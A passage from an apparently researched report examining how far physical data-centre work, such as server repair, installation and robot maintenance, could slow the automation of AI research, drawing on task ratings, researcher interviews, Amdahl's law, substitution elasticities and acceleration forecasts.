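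With up to eight retries allowed, the robots reached 99% success at several jobs, such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. If each try were independent, a robot that succeeded only 40% of the time would reach 99% within nine tries. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by rightly pointing out that recovering from a mistake is a useful skill, but a fragile fibre connector may not survive eight failed attempts. For the accelerator, they report only a "high success rate".

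All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, but two of them failed with real robots, where friction and movement varied from one attempt to the next. Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each cut the time to learn the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

If this approach works on data-centre hardware, AI agents could help remove one of the physical limits on their own usefulness. Software already provides a good automatic check by testing whether a link works after the robot plugs it in. Resetting the hardware between attempts is harder, because software cannot repair a bent pin. An operator would probably have to train robots on spare racks before using them on a running cluster.

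### Better robots or better racks

Operators could wait for robots that work in any rack, build a machine for each common job, or redesign the racks so that simpler robots can service them.

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Foxconn's wheeled humanoids | One robot could do many jobs in existing buildings | Poor transfer to unfamiliar equipment |
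| Special-purpose machines | Microsoft's reseating robot; the drilling fleet | Can become fast and reliable at one job | Each new job needs another machine or attachment |
| Racks designed for robots | Standard layouts with visual markers and clear space around parts | Makes the job easier for any robot | Doesn't help with older racks |

General-purpose robots would be the most useful, but they depend on solving the transfer problem. A special-purpose machine avoids much of that problem and makes sense for a job that recurs thousands of times, such as reseating one type of transceiver. It makes less sense for a motherboard swap, which involves many different movements and happens less often. Epoch AI expects purpose-built automation to outperform a general-purpose robot trained for only one task.

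Redesigning the rack makes the robot's job easier. The trade publication Data Center Frontier lists several features that help: consistent rack shapes, good lighting, clear labels and printed markers that robots use to find their position. Swapping server components is more feasible in racks built for robots than in a mixture of older ones. Data Center Frontier forecasts that basic handling jobs will take two to four years to move from remote control towards partial autonomy, and that facilities designed for robots will take longer.

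Some of these changes, such as moving the fragile cables that got in the way of Imbue's technicians, would also help people. Designs that leave broken parts in place could further reduce the number of repair jobs, so an operator might need robots for only a few common ones.

Leaving clear space around each part reduces the room for hardware, and the operator needs its suppliers to keep connectors in the same place from one generation to the next. A company that designs its own servers and racks, as Google does, can choose the spacing and connector positions itself, but one that buys GB300 systems has to work with the cabling NVIDIA chose.

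## How researchers rate the automation of infrastructure work

Each robot trial or diagnosis system covers one kind of job, so it can't show how infrastructure work compares with the rest of AI R&D. Some researchers have tried to make that comparison by breaking the work into tasks and estimating, or asking others to estimate, how far AI can do each one.

### Epoch AI's task list

The most detailed list comes from Denain, Kwon and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, who published it in June 2026. They present the ratings as their own views, not the organisation's. They modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET itself is too vague for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to solve problems "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

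The three wanted a full list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. A full list shows which parts of the job a rising score covers and which it leaves out.

They compiled more than sixty tasks from published research and brainstorming, in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry, names these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, the fourth, has three parts:

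- **Monitoring runs:** watching training and tests in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course
- **Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover
- **Inference reliability engineering:** keeping finished models available and responsive for the people who use them

Each task gets a score for how much current AI automates it:

| Score | What AI contributes |
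|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task, with a person driving and reviewing everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task, under a person's close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising and approving |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

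This scale suits coding better than repair. At levels 3 and 4, AI does the work while a person directs or supervises it. In Google's repair cycle, by contrast, software chooses the part and a technician swaps it. The diagnosis might score 4 or 5 and the swap 0. A single score of 3 for "repair a server" would wrongly suggest that a person was directing the software.

Epoch's researchers split a task whenever its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. Under that rule, diagnosing a fault and replacing a part would clearly be separate tasks.

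A low score can also be misleading because the scale measures what AI adds, and much of the automation in training clusters is ordinary software. If a simple script restarts failed runs, that task would score 0 on a literal reading of the scale, even though nobody has to do it any more.

Averages across the list can also mislead. If 57 of 60 tasks scored 5 and the three that required physical work stayed at 0, the average would be 4.75 and 95% of the tasks would be fully automated, but broken servers would still accumulate. Denain and his co-authors acknowledge that turning the ratings into a useful trend would require knowing which tasks matter for faster AI progress. Anthropic later found, using similar levels, that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D, but that figure is also a total and doesn't separate out hardware work.

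Some tasks on the list may exist only because people do the research. The authors' example is writing a memo of key findings, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways to share results. The same could be true of many infrastructure tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet of planned experiments. It is much less true of replacing a failed transceiver, because a team made up entirely of AI agents would also need the link to work, unless it could route around the fault.

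### What eight researchers said in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, had already sorted research tasks by how hard they seemed to automate. He interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open models. His classification puts infrastructure work in two different groups:

| Task | Owen's rating | Main reason |
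|---|---|---|
| Writing prototype code and debugging | Easier to automate | Coding assistants were improving, and a fix for a bug is fairly easy to check |
| Monitoring training runs, including detecting cluster problems and checking logs | Easier to automate | The work is often repetitive and takes a lot of time, though it may need high reliability |
| Organising distributed training, including sharing out accelerators and investigating network or hardware faults | Unclear | Training data leave out many of the details, and the work varies a lot by role |
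| Choosing research directions and interpreting results | Harder to automate | The work needs deep reasoning in new situations |

Detecting faults therefore looked easier to automate than diagnosing them. ByteDance's monitoring software has since supported the rating for detection, and Google's repair software has partly settled the rating for diagnosis, although not for network faults between servers.

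Interviewees based the explanation about missing training data on their own experience. One said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention. Another had reverse-engineered accelerators to write faster programs for them. A language model trained mainly on published text would have few examples of either kind of work in its training data.

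That obstacle has turned out to be smaller for a company that keeps good records, as Google does for its repairs, but tacit knowledge is still hard to capture.

The ratings for infrastructure are based on very few people, as only two of the eight researchers described organising and monitoring runs as separate kinds of work. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned it, while those who worked on large ones found it a serious challenge. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each was due to run. Another described launching many experiments and "making sure that they don't ever die" because of a cluster fault or another error.

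Owen also asked how to test whether AI could do each kind of work. One interviewee suggested testing "babysitting training runs" because it takes so much labour. Nobody proposed a concrete test for organising distributed training, although two interviewees stressed its importance. Outage benchmarks have since filled part of that gap, mostly for software faults.

Six of the eight interviewees said communication was important, by which they mostly meant informal collaboration within a project. They often mentioned papers and documentation as an afterthought. One interviewee had to keep up with messages because unanswered questions were delaying projects. Another said that few people were trying to build an automated manager. These comments suggest that coordination takes significant time in AI research, but the interviewees didn't estimate how much of that work an AI agent could take over.

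The researchers' forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Two expected AI to automate a large part of research engineering within five years, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One thought an assistant working alongside a researcher might raise productivity by 20–50% at most. One of the optimists imagined a model that would manage the code, run the experiments and perhaps "manage the upcoming training run". Two years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, which fits the optimists' view of coding but doesn't show whether they were right about running a cluster.

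### When "compute" includes the physical work

Interviewees in later studies often said that computing power would limit automated research. They may have partly meant the physical work of installing and maintaining the machines, but the studies rarely separate that work from computing power itself.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. The copies could do anything a person could do with a computer and the internet. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional compute.

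This scenario assumes that clusters keep arriving and working. The copies can't install or repair them, so somebody else must be doing it. The interviewers recognise in their list of limitations that maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure might not become automated immediately, and neither might meetings with stakeholders.

Most of the five named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. That is why they expected AI progress to become only about 2 to 20 times faster, despite 900 times as much thinking. The interviewers also asked how much a company would gain from sharing its people and idle accelerators better between teams. This is close to the problem of borrowing another team's servers, and the answers varied enormously:

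| Researcher | Overall speed-up of AI progress | Gain from sharing people and accelerators better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 times | Projects go 20% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | About as much as removing all bugs, which would make experiments 1.5 to 2 times faster |
| 3 | 20 times | Projects go 10 to 100 times faster, with great uncertainty |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | "Doesn't matter very much" |
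| 5 | 5 to 10 times | Projects go 5% faster |

Each overall figure is a period of normal progress divided by the time the researcher thought the same progress would take in the scenario. The period was ten years for every researcher except researcher 2 (five years) and researcher 3 (sixty years).

The answers ranged from 5% to a hundredfold, so an average would not be meaningful. The disagreement partly reflects different views of how companies work. One interviewee thought large gains were possible because executives hold up information and some teams do work of doubtful value. AI workers might avoid these problems, for example because many of them would share the same underlying model. But this interviewee also suspected that most progress came from a few exceptional experiments that would go ahead anyway. The interviews also include a warning that extra workers can slow a project by creating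 more work for each other, such as code to review.

One of the five researchers gave physical limits more weight than the scenario did, pointing out that fields such as robotics depend on real-world data, which arrive very slowly compared with AI thinking. The researcher suggested that the best use of so much thinking might therefore be to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback. A robot learning to handle fibre connectors also needs fast feedback, because it has to finish each attempt before it can learn from it.

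*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the views of a larger group, whom Field interviewed in August and September 2025. The 182 invitations led to interviews with 25 people. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

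Compute came up as a constraint in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues report no constraints involving hardware repair, technicians or access to a data centre.

This silence about physical work is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The interviewer asked how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and how to manage the risks, but not who would look after the machines. Some participants may have considered repairs unimportant, while others may have counted them as part of compute.

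For a company short of compute, repairs are probably a small part of the problem. Even if each repair took a week, less than 5% of a cluster would be out of use at Meta's expected failure rate. Buying chips, finding electricity and constructing buildings are likely to matter more. These also involve much physical work, but mostly by electricians, builders and factory workers rather than the technicians who reseat transceivers. The 11 mentions of compute should therefore not all be counted as evidence that hands-on work in data centers is important.

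Participants said more about coding. One researcher at a leading company argued that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, gives a reason to expect fast progress in coding: developers can check automatically whether code works, which makes it easier to train and test models. Hardware repair gives equally clear feedback, but much more slowly.

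### The CSET workshop's two answers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters together for a day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), puts infrastructure work at opposite ends of the problem.

The first is a list of tasks, ordered roughly by how difficult they seem to automate. "Provisioning and managing compute clusters" is in the easiest group, with coding, debugging and chip design. The harder tasks are running experiments, then proposing ideas, then leading a research programme. On this view, managing a cluster should be among the first jobs that AI masters.

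In the second scenario, AI automates much of AI R&D, but the unautomated work still limits overall progress. The report's examples of work that AI can't do in this scenario are inventing new research programmes and "operating data centers".

Both passages can be right if they refer to different parts of the job. Managing a cluster can mean sending remote commands, while operating a data centre also means replacing parts and dealing with contractors. The workshop report doesn't make this distinction, so a forecaster who relied on only one passage would get a very different idea of how soon AI could take over the work than one who relied on only the other.

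Progress on the lowest rung is also weak evidence that AI can run clusters. The benchmarks that Toner and colleagues name for that rung test fixing software, research engineering and recreating published papers, so a model could do well on all of them without having kept a cluster running.

The report is more careful about informal work. It describes "messy" tasks as those with vague instructions, a lot of background, other people to deal with or no clear measure of success. Borrowing a transceiver from another team in the middle of the night meets most of these conditions. Toner and colleagues say that AI evaluations greatly underrepresent messy tasks because clean ones are easier to write and grade. CoworkerBench and similar tests have appeared since the workshop, but they still rely on simulated colleagues.

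Participants also disagreed about what AI's current weaknesses mean for its future, and according to the report, new evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. In the report's example, one person takes AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while another blames poor software tools and expects rapid improvement once someone fixes them. People can disagree about robots in the same way. When a robot fails to plug in a cable, a pessimist concludes that physical work will hold AI back for a long time, while an optimist blames a lack of training data and expects AI to help produce it.

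In another of the workshop's scenarios, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Something similar is happening at Meta, where staff now supervise robots that are learning to do their colleagues' jobs. A fixed list of today's tasks would leave out such new work.

### Automation defined as remote work

Some definitions of automated AI research leave out physical work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, once set a capability threshold at the work of a "remote-only" researcher, so a model could cross it without being able to handle a server. Field and colleagues took their term for AI that automates AI R&D from an earlier definition, under which such a system could replace "any remote R&D workers" at a leading company. They used a looser version in their interviews.

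The restriction made sense for Anthropic's purpose. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. A model that could replace remote researchers might be dangerous even if technicians still repaired its servers, so Anthropic had no reason to wait for robots that could do the repairs before adding safeguards. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

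Readers can misjudge physical limits if they take such a threshold as a measure of the whole process. Suppose a laboratory asks its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Even if they say yes, the laboratory still needs its technicians, and a no might reflect the model's poor judgement about experiments rather than a physical limit. To learn about physical limits, the laboratory would also have to ask for reasons and include the people who look after the hardware.

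The same ambiguity affects public statements. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Many of them can see their companies' progress firsthand, so their warning deserves weight. But it concerns research, and it could prove correct even if people still do physical work such as installing servers.

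### Asking the people who do the repairs

Owen, Forethought and Field conducted 38 interviews between them, none with a data-centre technician. This matters because a researcher who submits a training job may see only that a spare replaced a failed server. The better the spares and recovery software, the less the researcher notices the repair. Researchers could underestimate the physical work that keeps their jobs running. They could also overestimate how much of it requires skill, or not realise that software already chooses most of the repairs at a company like Google.

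Technicians also have gaps in their knowledge. They know which connectors stick and which instructions make no sense, but they may not know what current AI agents can do with a server's logs. Like researchers whose employers sell AI, they have a stake in the answer. Asking technicians and researchers about the same narrowly defined tasks would show where they disagree.

Even careful ratings may predict little about what happens next. Owen reviewed earlier attempts to forecast automation from task features or patents and found that they explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during previous waves. Epoch's researchers have an easier job because they rate what AI does now, but anyone who uses their scores to forecast will face the same difficulty.

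Measurements could gradually replace some of these judgements. Epoch's researchers suggest classifying records of how AI companies use their own models, or asking researchers how much AI helps with each task. Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to see how they spend their time. All three methods work best for people who spend the day at a computer. To measure a technician's work, a data centre operator would need repair tickets that record the time spent waiting, walking to the rack, handling parts and talking to other teams.

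## Models of how much unautomated work slows AI research

Repair tickets could show how long physical work takes. How much that work slows AI research depends on what else has to wait for it. Amdahl's law, which Anthropic has applied to its bottleneck in code review, gives the simplest estimate:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of elapsed time that AI automates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With an s of 20, the results are:

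| Elapsed time still manual | Overall speed-up | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 4 times | 5 times |
| 5% | about 10 times | 20 times |
| 1% | about 17 times | 100 times |

In the 5% case, a 100-day project includes five days of manual work. AI cuts the other 95 days to 4.75, so the whole project takes 9.75 days, more than half of which is manual work.

The law applies to shares of time on the critical path, not shares of the number of tasks. Suppose a 100-day project has 1,000 tasks, 50 of which require physical work. Forty-nine are repairs to servers that spares have already replaced, so nobody waits for them. The other is commissioning a new cluster, which makes everyone wait 20 days. Physical work is 5% of the tasks but 20% of the elapsed time, so the speed-up is about 4 times, instead of the 10 times that the share of tasks would suggest. If the researchers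 could use an older cluster in the meantime, commissioning might not delay them at all.

Effective training time is a poor basis for estimating the manual share. Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators lost 3–5% of its time, but much of that can come from restarting software and repeating lost steps, which don't require a technician. The formula's unautomated part also includes time when nobody is working. For example, a faster agent can't shorten a 60-day training run unless it finds a better algorithm or gets more machines.

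### Whether more thinking can replace machines

Amdahl's law assumes that a faster laboratory would still do the same work in the same proportions, but researchers who are short of machines can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is how well extra amounts of one input make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, while if it is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for any shortage.

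Suppose a laboratory's compute stays fixed while AI gives it 100 times as much research labour. A common formula for combining the two, with equal weights, is:

output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

If compute and labour both start at 1, output also starts at 1. After the increase in labour, it depends almost entirely on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour |
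|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 1.98, and never more than 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | about 35 |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and machines gives the same answer as Amdahl's law with half the time automated. Anyone who applies that law to AI research therefore assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for machines.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what AI companies had bought. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more compute per employee as this happened.

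The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. These models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute is cheaper. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

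Random error probably doesn't explain the difference. Even with the larger of the paper's two sets of standard errors, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute, while the upper end of the range for near-frontier experiments is at most about 0.7. The answer depends on which description of research is right, and Whitfill and Wu don't think they can determine that from their data.

The most important data, on research compute, are also weak. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final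 training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not change, but a shift in the true ratio over the decade could change it a lot.

In both versions, "compute" means machines that people have already installed and keep repairing. If the elasticity is near zero, a late cluster delays research by about as much as it delays the experiments. If the elasticity is 2.58, researchers with enough AI help could make up much of the delay.

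### Better algorithms on the same machines

Some researchers expect the need for manual work to slow AI research little at first, because AI can improve its own algorithms on computers already installed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort needed to improve it has grown, and concludes that the software has probably improved faster.

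More efficient software lets the same machines run more automated researchers. If every doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, the same machines can run more than twice as many researchers, who then produce an even larger improvement, and progress accelerates. Forethought argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, "even with fixed computing power".

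Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a human team of constant size could also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

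- **Return to research:** About 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year.
- **Gain in capability from better algorithms:** About 6.5. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capability index.
- **Gain in research effort from more capable AI:** Unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

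Each additional point on the index corresponds to about 15% (1/6.5) more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over those 16 points, the gain is about 9% per point, less than the 15% above.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Research effort also grows less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only one of its inputs. But the gain per point has been rising, and an average can understate a recent jump. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have averaged 19% per point. Their calculation therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

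In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could employ the best human researchers in the world instead. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

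Their methods give different dates:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
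| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Like definitions based on remote work, the forecasts also leave out technicians.

In August, the group said in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had hardly changed. It has since changed its mind, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer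 that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best direct evidence that physical work is not yet slowing Anthropic down, but it is limited. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the material METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how closely METR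 looked at hardware.

### Experiments that need more machines

Others argue that AI research will keep needing more compute, in which case its pace would depend on how quickly hardware can be installed, powered and repaired. They can accept METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and still disagree about what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes much of it to the compute that the company uses for experiments.

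Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

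Having a reason to add compute doesn't prove that Anthropic added it in proportion. Anthropic has begun publishing how it allocates compute, and a long enough series of those figures could test the idea. Greenblatt's formula also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on the formula.

A company can increase its research compute without new machines by moving accelerators from other uses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100%. Reallocation can support a rapid acceleration for a while, but it can't replace new clusters indefinitely.

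New algorithms may need larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues review work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it again to 1,000 has no effect without more compute.

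This dependence may be weaker than history suggests. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best on large clusters. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a company that doubles its compute and halves the compute its algorithms need has four times as much effective compute. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

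Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and expected improvements made after a model's initial training to be most likely to speed up. Their answers predate the acceleration at Anthropic and come from only 18 people. The answers are consistent with the argument that software progress will speed up first, and imply that anything needing more machines will lag behind.

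Repair and installation would affect research very differently. The next table applies two assumptions about research to three invented problems. The first assumption is Greenblatt's formula with labour unchanged, and the second is that compute is the scarce input and labour can't replace any of it.

| Physical problem | Working compute, compared with no problem | Research speed, Greenblatt's formula | Research speed, no substitution |
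|---|---|---|---|
| Every repair takes a week, at Meta's expected failure rate | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Every new machine enters service a month late | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| For two years, crews can only double installed compute annually, while supply would allow 3.3-fold growth | 37% | 64% | 37% |

The month's delay and the 3.3-fold growth are based on an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. With a constant delay, a company always has the compute it would otherwise have had a month earlier, so its compute grows at the same rate. The large loss occurs when the workforce can't grow as fast as the supply of machines.

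It is unclear whether technicians are such a limit, because nobody has connected the reported shortages to slower growth in training clusters. Local opposition is better documented. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. More technicians or robots would not have prevented those cancellations.

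If software work speeds up, a fixed installation time becomes a longer delay relative to the research. If AI made research ten times faster, research that used to take five years could be done during a six-month installation. Companies would have a much stronger reason to shorten installations, but also to look for discoveries that don't require a new cluster.

### Where physical labour enters the feedback loops

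Both sides can be right about different kinds of progress. Forethought distinguishes a software loop, in which AI improves AI software, from a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips. A full-stack loop also includes producing more chips, so it extends to factories and their equipment.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Where physical labour enters |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Keeping existing machines running |
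| Chip technology | The design of chips, which factories then make | Making and testing new designs, then installing and commissioning them |
| Full stack | Software, chip designs and the amount of hardware produced | Building and running chip factories, power supplies and data centres, as well as all the work above |

The software loop needs some physical labour, though less than any other loop. In the worst case, a large cluster without repairs would lose more than a third of its servers in 60 days at Meta's expected failure rate. Under Greenblatt's formula, this loss would slow research by almost 20%.

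In the chip-technology loop, an AI system might finish a new design in a day, but the design improves nothing until a factory makes the chips and someone connects them. Each new generation of chips brings unfamiliar faults, so faster design could also add difficult commissioning work.

Physical labour affects every stage of the full-stack loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside algorithms could take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for algorithms. The article still expects these slower loops to transform society, even without superintelligence.

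Economic models suggest that automation can have a large effect even if physical work is not fully automated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Technological progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The simulation reaches a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

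That condition matters a great deal because it concerns what is in dispute. A model can show what would happen if the automation of physical work advanced quickly, but not whether robots will learn to handle fibre connectors on schedule. The infinity also comes from the mathematics. Real growth would meet some limit first, and the useful result is that growth might speed up for years before reaching it.

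A model can also leave out physical work by treating compute as limited only by money. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI raises income, which pays for more compute, and additions to compute rise in proportion to income. If income doubles but electricians and technicians can install only 50% more, the feedback is weaker than the model implies. The assumption is reasonable over a period long enough for a company to hire and train people, but much less so over a few months.

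### Faster growth in physical labour

Amdahl's law treats the unautomated share of work as fixed, but several newer models let it shrink as AI improves. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by a set percentage. If that percentage were 0.5%, technology would have to be four times better to halve the human-only share and 16 times better to quarter it.

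The model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI and leaves out compute shortages. Extending it to physical work would require a separate estimate of how quickly better AI reduces the need for people to do that work. Progress in coding might be a poor guide to that rate.

Some researchers, including some at Forethought, argue that physical labour could grow quickly once AI is capable enough. AI systems would first direct people. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could do a skilled job without years of training, because the AI would recognise the parts and explain each step. The profits would pay for robots, which would help build more robots.

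Having AI direct people has an advantage over waiting for robots, because people can already handle flexible cables. It could also relieve a shortage of experienced technicians by making beginners useful sooner. The AI would have to see the equipment correctly and give physically possible instructions. Older models failed at both in Karvonen's machining test.

Google's repair software already directs technicians in a simpler way, but it cut downtime by less than a fifth, partly because tests and waiting take up much of the repair time.

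Robots could grow in number much faster than skilled workers if factories could build them fast enough. A fleet of 10,000 would reach a million in less than seven years if it doubled every year, or in just over three if it doubled every six months. The added robots would help only if they could do the work.

The main objection is that robots have to learn from the physical world, where trials take time and can break things. Better AI may design a training method in seconds, but the robot still needs time to carry it out. How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose a robot can practise inserting a connector once a minute. In ten hours, it could make the 600 attempts needed to show 99.5% reliability. Showing that it damages a neighbouring cable less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials without damage, which would take one robot three weeks or a hundred robots five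 hours.

Slow trials are therefore a weak objection to automating short, common jobs that an operator can practise on spare racks. They matter more for rare repairs and for jobs where a mistake could destroy expensive parts. Adding robots doesn't always shorten learning in proportion. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, eight robots took a little under half as long as one.

Simulation could reduce the number of physical trials, but someone has to check that what a robot learns in simulation works on real equipment. To keep up, robots would have to learn each new design faster than manufacturers replace it, and a faster chip-technology loop would give them less time.

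### The missing share of elapsed time

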